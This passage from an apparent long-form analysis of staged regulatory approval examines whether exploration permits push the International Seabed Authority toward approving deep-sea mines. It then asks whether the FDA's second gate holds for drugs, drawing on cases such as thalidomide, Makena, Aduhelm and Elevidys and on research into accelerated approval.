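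In 2007 the USDA fined Scotts $500,000, then the largest penalty it could impose, for failing to contain the grass. In 2015 the company promised never to sell it and to help landowners control it for several years. The USDA approved the grass for unrestricted planting in January 2017, over the objections of farmers and irrigation managers who were still trying to get rid of it. The approval ended the department's authority over the grass.

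## Does permission to explore become a claim to mine?

A nodule-collecting machine cannot reproduce or spread, so a test on the seabed does not turn into a mine by itself. If exploration makes mining harder to refuse, it is because of the explorer's legal rights, the rules for voting on its application, and the money that companies and governments have already spent. The International Seabed Authority (ISA) has signed exploration contracts since 2001, so it has a long record on all three.

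### What an exploration contract grants

The International Seabed Authority's exploration regulations (2013) distinguish exploration from mining by purpose. An explorer may test collecting machines, processing plants and transport systems, and the regulations set no tonnage at which a test counts as mining.

A company normally applies for an area large enough for two mines. The ISA reserves half of it for developing countries or for the Enterprise, its own mining arm, and gives the company exclusive rights to explore the other half. That half may cover up to 150,000 square kilometres, more than the area of Greece. A company with an area that large must hand back half of it after eight years.

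The contract lasts 15 years. The company must then apply to mine, obtain an extension or leave. The ISA's Council must extend the contract, by up to five years at a time, if the company has tried in good faith to do the work but could not get ready to mine for reasons beyond its control. It must also extend the contract if mining would not yet be profitable. A company that applies to mine at least 90 days before its contract expires keeps its exploration rights until the ISA decides.

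In return, the company collects the evidence for the second decision. Before it starts, it must assess the likely effects of its exploration and propose a way to monitor them. It then gathers environmental baseline data throughout the contract. It must also spend an agreed minimum each year, and may later count this spending as part of the cost of developing a mine. The company can therefore cite an investment that the ISA required as a reason for approval.

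When the company applies to mine, it has "a preference and a priority" over other applicants for the same nodules, but this does not entitle it to the ISA's approval. The standard contract confers only the rights it expressly grants, which do not include a right to mine. American law goes further and entitles an eligible explorer to a recovery permit.

The priority is hard to take away, however. The Council must tell the company which requirements it has failed to meet, allow it a reasonable time to comply, hear its side and rely on substantial evidence. Even then, the company keeps its priority until it has had a chance to exhaust its appeals. The Council can also close an area to mining if there is substantial evidence of a risk of serious harm. To do so, it needs good data about the area, and most of those data come from the companies.

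### Promoter, regulator and customer for data

Under the Law of the Sea Convention, the ISA must develop the minerals of the international seabed for the benefit of humanity and protect the marine environment from the effects of mining, two tasks that can conflict. The ISA would collect royalties from mining and share them among countries, and its commercial arm, the Enterprise, could mine on its own account. Members pay for the ISA's administration until it has enough income of its own, so they would save money if mining began.

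The revenue to be shared may be too small to sway many governments. At the ISA's July 2026 session, the campaign group Oceans North cited an economic model in which seabed mining would cost land-based producers $1.9 billion in a peak year, far more than the ISA would earn. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), some delegates already doubted there would be much to share.

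Relying on the companies for information is probably the more serious problem. *Charting the Deep* (2025) argues that companies have supplied or sponsored most of what is known about ecosystems in the mining area, which helps them shape the guidelines for the rules they will have to follow. It finds few truly independent ways to verify the data. In July 2026, Germany proposed that independent experts monitor at least the early phase of mining and that data go straight to the ISA where possible. Several delegations supported this, a few opposed it, and others worried about duplication.

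The data may also fall short of what the second decision requires. Sissel Eriksen, who chairs the ISA's Legal and Technical Commission, told the Council in July that most companies were carrying out their plans satisfactorily and that some had done excellent science. But she said many needed to explain better how their studies would support a baseline or a future impact assessment. A network of deep-sea scientists added that some companies sample much more intensively than others, which could leave large gaps. Some delegates wanted to delete a draft requirement for at least 15 years of monitoring data, the full length of an exploration contract, before mining.

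### How the Council votes on a mine

The Commission, which now has 41 members, reviews each application and makes a recommendation. The Council, made up of 36 countries, then decides. A 1994 agreement, which rewrote the Convention's mining rules to win over industrial countries, introduced a form of default approval. If the Commission recommends a mining plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority of the members voting, including a majority in each of its four chambers.

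Three of the chambers have four members each. They represent major consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining, and major exporters. The fourth consists of the developing countries elected to the remaining seats. The table shows what happens to a plan the Commission has recommended, assuming all 36 members vote.

| Vote in the Council | Result |
|---|---|
| 24 to reject, with a majority in every chamber | Rejected |
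| 23 to reject, 13 to approve | Approved |
| 34 to reject, 2 from the same four-member chamber to approve | Approved |
| No decision within the time limit, normally 60 days | Approved |

The Commission can decide by a simple majority. In an extreme case, 21 experts could recommend a mine and two governments could stop the other 34 from rejecting it. If the Commission advises against a plan or makes no recommendation, supporters instead need a two-thirds majority to approve it.

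Default approval protects a company from spending years on exploration and then being refused permission to mine for political reasons. But it also means that if doubtful members of the Council delay or cannot agree, they help the applicant.

However, the Council adopts regulations by consensus. One determined member can therefore delay the rules for mining, even though 34 members might be unable to stop a mine.

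### The two-year rule

Opponents of mining could use the need for consensus to prevent it, by refusing to agree on the rules. The 1994 agreement limits this tactic. A country whose company intends to apply for a mining contract can ask the Council to finish the regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "none the less consider and provisionally approve" the plan, using the Convention and whatever rules it has.

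In June 2021 Nauru, a Pacific island country of about 12,000 people, became the first to make this request. It sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of The Metals Company. The deadline was 9 July 2023.

Governments disagreed about what would happen then. Some read the clause as requiring the Council to approve any pending plan. Others thought the Council had to consider a plan but could still reject it under its normal voting rules. The agreement was also unclear about whether a company with provisional approval could start mining. In March 2023 the Council declared that commercial mining should not take place without regulations, but it did not settle how it would handle an application.

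The deadline passed with no regulations and no application. Later that month the Council set a new target of 2025, which it also missed. The Metals Company had planned to apply to the ISA in June 2025 but turned to the United States that spring, so nobody has tested the two-year rule. The clause remains in force, and a company that applied now could argue that the Council must consider its plan immediately.

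The rule changed the negotiations, though it produced neither the regulations nor a mine. It set a timetable for a body that had been working without one, and it made failure to agree riskier for countries that wanted strict regulations.

### The regulations after the 2026 sessions

The Council met in March and July 2026 and again adopted no mining regulations. In July delegates worked from the third revision of a combined draft but still disagreed about environmental costs, liability and the rights of coastal countries, among other matters. The Council asked its secretariat to draft a timetable by 31 October for discussion in March 2027. By the end of July, 46 countries supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause. Their support matters politically, but it does not change the number of votes needed to reject a mine.

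One unresolved question is how many gates there should be. Belgium, China and Germany, which lead the discussions on this point, described two kinds of trial. A company would carry out reduced-scale test mining under its exploration contract to collect field data for its impact assessment. Once it had a mining contract, it would carry out pilot mining to check the commercial system and its cumulative effects before production began.

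Many delegates accepted this outline but disagreed about whether the Council should have to approve the move from pilot mining to production. Some regarded this as a scientific matter for the Commission. One delegate thought two trials would be too expensive, and many wanted exemptions for equipment that companies had already proved elsewhere.

The pilot would supply the best evidence about a full mining system, but only after the Council had granted the mining contract. Unless it had to make a further decision before production, the Council would have approved the mine without seeing that evidence. Even if the Council could still refuse production, it would be under more pressure to approve because the company would already have a mining contract and an expensive fleet.

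### The extension of NORI's contract

NORI signed its exploration contract on 22 July 2011, so the 15 years ended in July 2026. It applied for a five-year extension in January. By then its parent company had applied to mine in the Pacific under American law, and the Council had ordered an inquiry into whether companies were breaking their obligations to the ISA.

The ISA's Secretary-General wrote to 21 contractors as part of the inquiry. All said they had nothing to disclose, and two called the request unlawful. At the end of May, NORI and a sister company sponsored by Tonga brought cases against the ISA in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a branch of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) calls the cases the first judicial examination of the limits of the ISA's discretion.

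On 18 July the Chamber issued temporary orders while it considered the cases. It unanimously told the ISA to follow due process in both the inquiry and the extension, according to Transnational Dispute Management's *Nauru Ocean Resources Inc v International Seabed Authority* (2026). It did not order the ISA to grant the extension, as Greenpeace pointed out, but the Council granted it anyway two days later, effective from 22 July (International Seabed Authority, 2026).

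Several governments, including France and Germany, said the extension did not limit what the ISA might do after the inquiry. Greenpeace questioned whether NORI had acted in good faith, because data it gathered under its ISA contract had informed its parent's American applications. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the ISA found NORI had met all the criteria.

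Those criteria leave the Council little room to refuse. The first permission therefore does bind the ISA, but it secures only more exploration. The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions* (2026) says that countries and companies have invested significant capital in the expectation of transparent, predictable and fairly applied rules, but the ISA could apply its rules fairly and still refuse a mine.

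Using the data in the United States is a greater threat to the second decision. The ISA permitted research to inform its own judgement, but a company can take the results to a regulator that is more likely to approve. Greenpeace also argued that the ISA contracts keep rivals out of the area while the parent company seeks permission elsewhere. In the earlier example's terms, exploration may have raised e, the chance that a project goes ahead even if the regulator refuses it.

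### The 2022 collector test

NORI's largest piece of research was a nodule collection test in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone between September and November 2022. The ISA allowed the test after the Commission reviewed NORI's environmental impact statement. Allseas, an offshore engineering company, ran it from a converted drilling ship called the *Hidden Gem*. A tracked machine drove more than 80 kilometres across the seabed at a depth of over 4 kilometres and picked up about 4,500 tonnes of nodules. A pipe carried more than 3,000 tonnes of them to the ship.

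Scientists on a second ship monitored the test, largely at the company's expense. They took samples before and after the machine passed and used instruments on the seabed and in the water to follow the sediment. The equipment did not work perfectly, and at one point water containing sediment and nodule fragments overflowed into the sea at the surface. The public learned of the spill when Greenpeace released a video in January 2023. The ISA concluded that the spill had not threatened serious harm.

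In December 2025, Stewart and colleagues reported that two months after the test, there were 37% fewer small animals living in the sediment in the machine's tracks, and the number of species had fallen by 32%. Where sediment had settled but the machine had not driven, they found no fall in the number of animals, although the balance between species had changed.

Dowd and colleagues studied the waste water, which the ship returned to the sea at a depth of about 1,200 metres. Its particles were much less nutritious than the natural particles that animals there eat. The researchers warned that full-scale mining could dilute the food supply of more than half the zooplankton at that depth, and so affect the fish and other animals that feed on them.

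Two months is too short to show whether the seabed recovers, but a company's 1979 test of a mining machine in the same zone gives some idea. In 2025, Jones and colleagues reported that the machine's tracks were still visible after 44 years. Some animals had begun to return, but larger ones that live attached to the seabed were still scarce.

The 2022 test counts as research under the ISA's definition, and it yielded knowledge that samples and computer models alone could not have provided. Studies of nodule mining often assume a mine that produces 3 million tonnes a year. Such a mine would lift the test's 3,000 tonnes in about nine hours, so the test was small compared with commercial mining, although the damage along its tracks may last for decades.

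But the test also served a commercial purpose, by showing investors that the machine worked and supplying nodules for a trial at a Japanese smelter. Drug trials also serve a company's interests and are still research. Staged licensing depends on whether the regulator can use unfavourable results. The findings about animals in the tracks would help the ISA set conditions or justify a refusal, if the voting rules let it act on them.

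The test could not show the cumulative effect of many machines working for years. Only an operation closer to a commercial mine could, which is why the dispute over approval after pilot mining is important.

### Solwara 1

Papua New Guinea's government regulated a seabed mining project that it also partly owned. In 1997, it granted a licence to explore its seabed for metal sulphides. Nautilus Minerals, a Canadian company, later found copper and gold about 1,600 metres down in the Bismarck Sea, at a site called Solwara 1. The government issued an environmental permit in 2009 and a 20-year mining lease in January 2011.

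The state had an option to buy up to 30% of the project. After a long dispute over payment, it took 15% in 2014 and put in about $113 million, which it had to borrow. Nautilus had three huge seabed machines built but could not keep up the payments for its support ship, which the shipyard sold to someone else. The company sought protection from its creditors in 2019 and went into liquidation without mining the site commercially. James Marape, the prime minister, called the venture a total failure.

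The state had granted both permits before it paid for its shares, so the investment did not secure the permits. It may have weakened supervision afterwards, because any suspension would have reduced the value of the state's own shares. In 2017 coastal communities went to court to obtain documents about the project's approval and environmental effects.

Solwara 1 is poor evidence that exploration leads inevitably to mining, because the company had a mining lease, a government partner and finished machines, and still failed for lack of money. It does show that when a project goes wrong, a public investor loses both as the guardian of the sea and as a shareholder. The ISA would face a similar conflict if the Enterprise entered a joint venture with a company whose mine the Council had to regulate.

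### Fermi 1 and the argument from momentum

The US Supreme Court considered this kind of pressure in a case about Fermi 1, an experimental nuclear reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission let the Power Reactor Development Company build it, although the agency's safety advisers had said there was not enough information to be sure it could operate safely there. The agency replied that it would settle the question before it allowed the reactor to run.

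Labour unions challenged the permit. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the Court ruled 7–2 for the agency. Justice William Brennan wrote that the law set up a two-step procedure and that a final finding on safety could wait for the second step. The company was building at its own risk, and he warned that "all its funds may go for naught". The majority refused to assume that this spending would influence the agency's judgement.

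Justice William Douglas, joined by Hugo Black, thought this was unrealistic. Once a company had invested millions, he wrote, the momentum would be on its side, and "no agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant'". He meant that officials also have a reputation to protect, because a refusal at the second step makes their first decision look foolish.

The agency allowed Fermi 1 to start up in 1963. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted, but no one was injured. The reactor closed for good in 1972. This history does not prove that Douglas was right, because the agency might have licensed the reactor even if no one had yet spent anything on it. Shoreham shows that authorities sometimes let an expensive plant go to waste.

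But momentum does not depend on weak or biased officials. Suppose that exploring a site costs 60, mining it costs another 20, and the metal is worth 100. Mining also does environmental harm valued at 30.

| | Before exploration | After exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the metal | 100 | 100 |
| Cost still to pay | −80 | −20 |
| Environmental harm | −30 | −30 |
| Net benefit of going ahead | −10 | +50 |

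An honest regulator that compares costs and benefits would reject this project at the start but approve it after exploration, even though it has learned nothing in between. Before exploration, the project is worth stopping if the harm exceeds 20. Afterwards, the threshold rises to 80, because the company has already spent the 60 and a refusal would not recover it.

Brennan's answer, that the company builds at its own risk, addresses fairness to the company but not this change in the calculation. A fixed limit on environmental harm would address the change. If the regulator decides in advance to refuse any mine whose harm exceeds 25, the amount the company has spent does not affect the decision. The regulator must then be willing to enforce the limit even when approval would, at that stage, bring a net benefit.

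### Thirty-one contracts and no mine

The ISA's own record is the strongest evidence against the momentum argument. It has issued 31 exploration contracts, the first about 25 years ago, but has never authorised a commercial mine. Companies and governments have spent heavily on surveys, ships and machines, yet the Council has let its own deadlines pass. If spending on exploration made approval inevitable, there would probably be at least one mine by now.

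Spending can also fall when the prospects for mining get worse. Eriksen reported in July that many companies had spent much less on exploration than planned and blamed the lack of mining regulations. Uncertainty about permission to mine thus limits the momentum toward mining, but it also reduces the research that the ISA needs for a good decision.

The record is less reassuring about whether the Council could refuse an application to mine. No company has yet submitted one to the ISA, so the Council has never had to reject one. For most of the period, metals were too cheap or the technology too immature for mining to be profitable, and regulations for mining were missing throughout. Twenty-five years without a mine show that exploration does not automatically lead to mining, but not that the Council could gather 24 votes, with a majority in every chamber, against a plan its own experts had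 recommended.

The voting rules favour a recommended plan, so the best chance to refuse a bad one comes earlier, when the Commission decides what to recommend. The ISA is developing numerical limits on environmental effects, and Ireland wants them to cover toxicity, cloudy water, noise and light. If the regulations required the Commission to reject any plan that would exceed these limits, a harmful project would no longer be approved by default. Brazil warned in July that there was too little science to set some of the limits. If so, the ISA would need better exploration data to set the limits as well as to apply them.

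## Does the second gate hold once a product is wanted? Medicines

The International Seabed Authority has never had to rule on a mine, but the FDA has been ruling on new drugs since 1938. By the time the agency decides, a company may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars and patients may be desperate for the drug. Its record is the best available evidence on whether a regulator can refuse a product that people want.

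### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first submit an Investigational New Drug application to the FDA. According to Junod's official history, *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, the application must include the results of animal safety tests, details of how the company makes the drug and a plan for the first trial. An ethics committee must also approve the plan. The company may start after 30 days unless the FDA puts the trial on hold, in which case the company must first answer the agency's objections. The FDA can also halt a trial that has already begun.

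Trials then go through three phases. The percentages in the table come from a study by the American biotechnology trade group BIO and its partners, which covered drugs in development between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | Usual number of people | Main purpose | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20–100 | Find a safe dose | 52% |
| Phase II | Up to several hundred | Look for signs of benefit and for side effects | 29% |
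| Phase III | 300–3,000 | Measure benefit and harm, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment | 58% |
| Marketing application | None | FDA review of all the results | 91% |

Multiplying these rates shows that about 8% of drugs that enter trials reach the market. A company can pass the first gate and begin trials unless the FDA objects, but it needs the FDA's approval to pass the second and sell the drug.

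Companies know roughly what evidence the FDA will accept, and they abandon most of the drugs that fall short before applying. The second gate can therefore be strong although the FDA approves 91% of applications. Even after Phase III, the most expensive stage, companies never apply for approval of 42% of drugs. Unlike the exploration in the seabed example, a failed drug trial changes what everyone thinks the product is worth, so the company usually writes off the money it spent.

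### Why a drug trial can stop

A tablet does not reproduce, so the company can count the doses it ships, and a patient who stops taking them will soon have none left in the body. Doctors who run trials must keep records of what happened to the drug and obtain each participant's informed consent, as *Investigator Responsibilities in Clinical Research* explains. In many large trials, an independent board also reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial.

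Selling an unapproved drug is also illegal and hard to hide, so the chance that a rejected product reaches the public anyway (e) is low. Most of these protections are newer than the FDA's power to keep a drug off the market. The United States adopted many of them after a drug that never went on sale reached thousands of people.

### Thalidomide as an "investigational" drug

Before 1962, a company could send an experimental drug to any qualified investigator as long as it labelled the drug as experimental, according to *Orphans in the Market*. The FDA had the authority to regulate this practice but had not used it.

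In 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, was not satisfied with the evidence of safety and kept asking for more. In November 1961, reports from Germany linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. Worldwide, thalidomide caused more than 10,000 birth defects.

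The FDA did not approve thalidomide during this period, but Americans still took it. Tantibanchachai, in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, reports that Richardson-Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported having babies with deformities. The FDA at first believed that only a few dozen doctors had the drug, according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024). Many patients did not know that the drug was experimental, and Junod notes that even some doctors were confused about its status.

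Kelsey withheld permission at the second gate, which prevented a much larger disaster. But the permission to research was so loose that it allowed a small deployment. That deployment also produced very little knowledge, because the law did not require doctors to record whom they treated or to follow up with those patients.

The 1962 drug law and the regulations that followed it closed most of the gap:

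- A company had to send the FDA its trial plan and animal data before testing a drug on people.
- Investigators had to supervise the work themselves, keep records and agree not to pass the drug to others.
- Patients had to give informed consent, although Congress let doctors skip this if they thought it was not feasible or not in the patient's interests. Later rules narrowed the exception.
- A company could no longer start selling a drug because the FDA had failed to object in time.

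The FDA did approve thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, once it could control who received the drug. Doctors and patients had to register, and women had to take regular pregnancy tests and use two forms of contraception.

### TGN1412

Research can harm people even when they have consented and the records are good. On 13 March 2006, a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412, which the German company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. Two other men received a placebo. The dose was one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. Within about 90 minutes the six men began to have a severe immune reaction, and all went into intensive care with failing organs. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

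British regulators, who had authorised the trial, found no fault in how the drug was made or given that could explain the reaction. Researchers later traced the reaction to a difference between species. The human immune cells that overreacted carry the molecule that TGN1412 attaches to, but the corresponding cells in the monkeys do not.

The staff had injected the men about ten minutes apart, so all six had received the drug before the first became ill. An official expert group recommended longer gaps between volunteers for new kinds of drug. It also recommended that researchers base the first dose on the smallest amount that might have an effect, as well as on how much animals could tolerate. When a Russian company tested the antibody some years later, it started with a thousandth of the London dose and saw no such reaction.

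Longer gaps between doses help only if researchers use them to check on the volunteers already dosed. In another early trial, in Rennes, France, in January 2016, a volunteer went to hospital one evening, and staff gave five others their next dose the following morning. The first volunteer died, and four of the other five developed neurological problems.

Such disasters are rare. In 2015 Emanuel and colleagues reviewed 394 Phase I trials run by the drug company Pfizer, in which about 11,000 healthy volunteers took an experimental drug. Of these volunteers, 34 (0.3%) had serious medical problems, and none died from a drug. Requiring separate permission for sale would not have protected the men at Northwick Park, but the harm could not spread beyond them.

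### How accelerated approval works

The AIDS epidemic led the FDA to let some drugs through the second gate early. Under accelerated approval, which dates from 1992, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease before proving that it helps patients feel better, function better or live longer. The company must first show that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. It must then run a confirmatory trial, usually while it sells the drug. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw approval.

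The FDA's main drug centre approved 307 drugs in this way between 1992 and 2023, according to *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). The inspector general notes that neither the law nor the FDA defines how likely "reasonably likely" is.

A drug can improve a surrogate measure while making patients more likely to die. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. In a trial of two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died over about ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

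Accelerated approval postpones the last part of the research until after the second gate. This can work only if the regulator is willing to take a drug away from people who are already using it.

### Makena

Makena was a hormone injection for women who had previously given birth early. FDA reviewers doubted the company's trial and its surrogate endpoint, a reduction in births before a particular week of pregnancy. It took three rounds of review before all the reviewers supported approval, in 2011. HHS OIG reports that the statistician came to support it because a confirmatory trial would address most of the remaining concerns.

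That trial took eight years. Once American doctors could prescribe Makena, few pregnant women wanted to risk receiving a placebo, so about 60% of the 1,708 participants came from Russia and Ukraine. The 2019 results showed no benefit. Of the women who received the drug, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on the placebo, and babies in the drug group were no healthier.

The company defended the drug by arguing that the participants had been at lower risk than American patients, so the result might not apply in the United States. The trial was less relevant to American women because the drug had gone on sale early.

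An advisory committee voted 9–7 for withdrawal, but the company refused to withdraw Makena. In October 2020 the FDA proposed withdrawing it, and the company requested a hearing, which took place two years later. A second committee then voted 14–1 against the drug. The FDA withdrew it in April 2023, twelve years after approving it and about four years after the trial had failed.

### Aduhelm

Biogen tested Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, in two identical trials to see whether it slowed mental decline. It stopped both in 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. The final data showed a benefit in one trial but not the other.

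FDA staff worked with Biogen to explain the difference. The agency's file documents five meetings between July 2019 and July 2020, but congressional investigators counted at least 40. In November 2020, the FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether the successful trial could count as primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The agency's own statistical reviewer also objected.

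In June 2021 the FDA gave Aduhelm accelerated approval instead, because it reduced amyloid plaques, deposits of protein in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Biogen's two trials were not designed to test the drug on that basis. The FDA had never asked its advisers to vote on accelerated approval, and three of them resigned in protest.

Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for the drug. In 2022 Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, decided to cover it only for patients in certain clinical trials. This largely restored the separation that the FDA had given up, because most patients could now get the drug only by taking part in research. In 2024 Biogen stopped selling the drug and ended the trial meant to test whether it helps patients, so that question remains unanswered.

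The FDA's reasoning about plaques was better than its critics acknowledged. A confirmatory trial later showed that lecanemab, a similar drug that Biogen helped develop, benefits patients. But a regulator that changes its standard after seeing the results loses the main advantage of announcing it in advance, and other companies will expect the regulator to do the same for them.

In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Patients lack a protein called dystrophin, and key FDA staff thought a drug would have to raise it to about 10% of the normal level to be reasonably likely to help. Eteplirsen raised it to less than 1%. The head of the agency's drug centre supported approval anyway, partly because the company might otherwise be unable to pay for further research. A reviewer of a later drug with a similar effect doubted that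 it met the standard for approval but felt bound by the earlier approvals.

These cases are not typical. HHS OIG examined 24 accelerated approvals, including ten it chose because people had raised concerns about them. Only Makena, Aduhelm and eteplirsen showed problems of this kind. But the sample suggests that the standard is most likely to slip when a disease is serious and patients have few other treatments.

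### How often the later trials are finished

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the HHS inspector general, covers all 278 accelerated approvals by the FDA's main drug centre up to the end of 2021. The confirmatory trials that companies had promised were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four of those 35 were between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on the drugs with overdue trials.

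The worst delays can continue after the original company stops marketing the drug. The FDA approved ProAmatine, a treatment for low blood pressure on standing, in 1996 and tried to withdraw it in 2010. By 2022 the original company had stopped marketing it, but other companies were still selling copies without complete evidence of the benefits and risks, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2022).

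Finishing a trial is not enough if the regulator accepts weak results. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, used public records to follow cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early. They first looked at 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, so each company had had more than five years to finish its trial.

| Outcome after a median of 6.3 years | Share of the 46 |
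|---|---|
| FDA converted the approval to a regular one | 63% |
| Approval withdrawn | 22% |
| Confirmatory trial still going on | 15% |

Only 43% had shown that they helped patients live longer or better. Liu and colleagues also examined the 48 approvals from 2013 to 2023 that the FDA had converted to regular ones. The FDA based 40% of these conversions on longer survival and 44% on the time before the cancer grew or the patient died, which is often a poor guide to how long patients live. It based most of the rest on tumour shrinkage, and it converted one approval even though the trial had failed.

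The study may be too harsh on drugs whose benefits take longer than five years to appear. It may also be too generous, since a statistically significant gain can be too small to matter to patients. Either way, the FDA loses its leverage over the company at conversion. In *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), the American Association for Cancer Research's account of the study, Cliff says that after conversion it is harder to get further trials finished on time and to withdraw a drug.

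### The 2022 reform

After the dispute over Aduhelm, Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in December 2022. The agency can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. This addresses the difficulty Makena's makers faced, because patients are more willing to join a trial when they cannot yet get the drug any other way. Companies must also report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year, and the law created a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs.

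Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026), in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, describe how the FDA has used these powers. By 2025 it had published guidance under which a trial counts as under way only if the company has begun enrolling patients, is making progress and has a realistic completion date.

Withdrawals have become much more common, although the increase began before the reform. The FDA withdrew six accelerated approvals for cancer between 1999 and 2021, and 25 from then until early 2026. Most companies withdraw a drug when the agency asks, and only three have ever fought a proposed withdrawal. The process took 11 months for Avastin as a breast cancer treatment and 30 months for Makena under the old rules, and seven months for the blood cancer drug Pepaxto under the new ones.

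On 30 September 2026, the FDA withdrew its approval of Zepzelca for people whose small cell lung cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy, because a confirmatory trial had not shown longer survival. The drug remains approved for another use, in combination with a second medicine (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). Withdrawals often remove a use rather than the drug itself, so doctors can still legally prescribe it.

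The agency has also refused drugs at the early stage. That same month, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo dropped a plan to seek accelerated approval for another lung cancer drug after the FDA indicated that their data would not support it. The companies lost a lead over several competitors as a result, according to Fidler (2026) in *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC*.

### Elevidys and the limits of the reform

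The FDA has been much less steady with Elevidys, a $3.2 million gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. It gave the drug accelerated approval in 2023. In the confirmatory trial, treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale, compared with 1.9 points for those on a placebo. The difference could have been due to chance, but the FDA still granted regular approval for children who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not. It gave weight to parents and patient groups, who valued improvements on secondary measures such as how fast a child could stand up.

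Several patients then died of acute liver failure. In 2025 the FDA demanded that the company stop shipping Elevidys, but the agency did not follow the withdrawal procedure in its own guidance. Parents campaigned to get the drug back, and the FDA soon allowed its use again in patients who could walk. In 2023 the FDA could have refused Elevidys and told families that nobody knew whether it worked, but by 2025 it was taking away a treatment many of them believed in.

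The reform does not cover drugs with regular approval, even when important safety questions remain open. In 2021 the FDA approved Tavneos for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, over the objections of some of its experts. It also ordered a safety study of 300 patients. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that the company had enrolled 21 by autumn 2025. Liver damage was one of the dangers the study was supposed to assess, and the FDA had meanwhile identified dozens of cases that the drug had possibly or probably caused. In April 2026 the agency proposed withdrawing the drug.

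Surrogate endpoints are also common outside the accelerated pathway. Over the past two decades, most FDA approvals of cancer drugs for adults were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate endpoints, according to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*. If the FDA tightens the conditions for accelerated approval but not for regular approval, companies have a reason to seek regular approval instead.

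### The patients' case for early access

A person who is dying may have nothing to gain from waiting for better evidence. In 1986, researchers stopped a trial of the AIDS drug AZT early because 19 of the 137 patients on placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on the drug. The FDA approved AZT the following March, but activists argued that the agency was letting people with AIDS die while it studied other drugs. In October 1988, more than a thousand of them surrounded its headquarters.

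Some patients claim a right to take unapproved drugs at their own risk. Abigail Burroughs, a student with head and neck cancer, tried to get the experimental drug Erbitux but did not qualify for a trial. She died in 2001 at 21, and the FDA later approved the drug for her type of cancer. Her father's campaign group sued for access to drugs that had passed Phase I. A federal appeals court ruled 8–2 in 2007 that the Constitution gave terminally ill patients no such right.

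Too much caution about ordinary drugs can also cause delay. The FDA approved an average of 46 new drugs a year before the 1962 law took effect and about 16 a year in the following decade. Critics blamed the law for keeping useful medicines from patients. The drop in approvals alone cannot show how many people died for lack of such medicines, since one purpose of the law was to keep out drugs that did not work.

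AZT's later history also supports the case for caution. Doctors began giving it to people who had HIV but no symptoms, because it raised their count of an important type of immune cell. In 1994 a trial of 1,749 such people in Britain, Ireland and France found that those who started AZT immediately lived no longer than those who waited to start until they became ill.

### Lives gained and lives lost

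Two studies have estimated how much longer cancer patients lived because of accelerated approval. The first, *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* (2024), modelled 69 treatments that the FDA approved between 2006 and 2022. It estimated that about 911,000 patients gained a total of 263,000 years of life, or between 148,000 and 368,000 under different assumptions. The drug company Johnson & Johnson promotes the study on its website.

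Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, are more critical. They estimated that about 179,000 Medicare patients gained a total of 76,000 years of life from early access to drugs for 90 uses. Three of those uses accounted for 68% of the gain, while 41 produced none and four probably shortened lives. About 17% of the patients took a drug for a use that the FDA or the company later withdrew.

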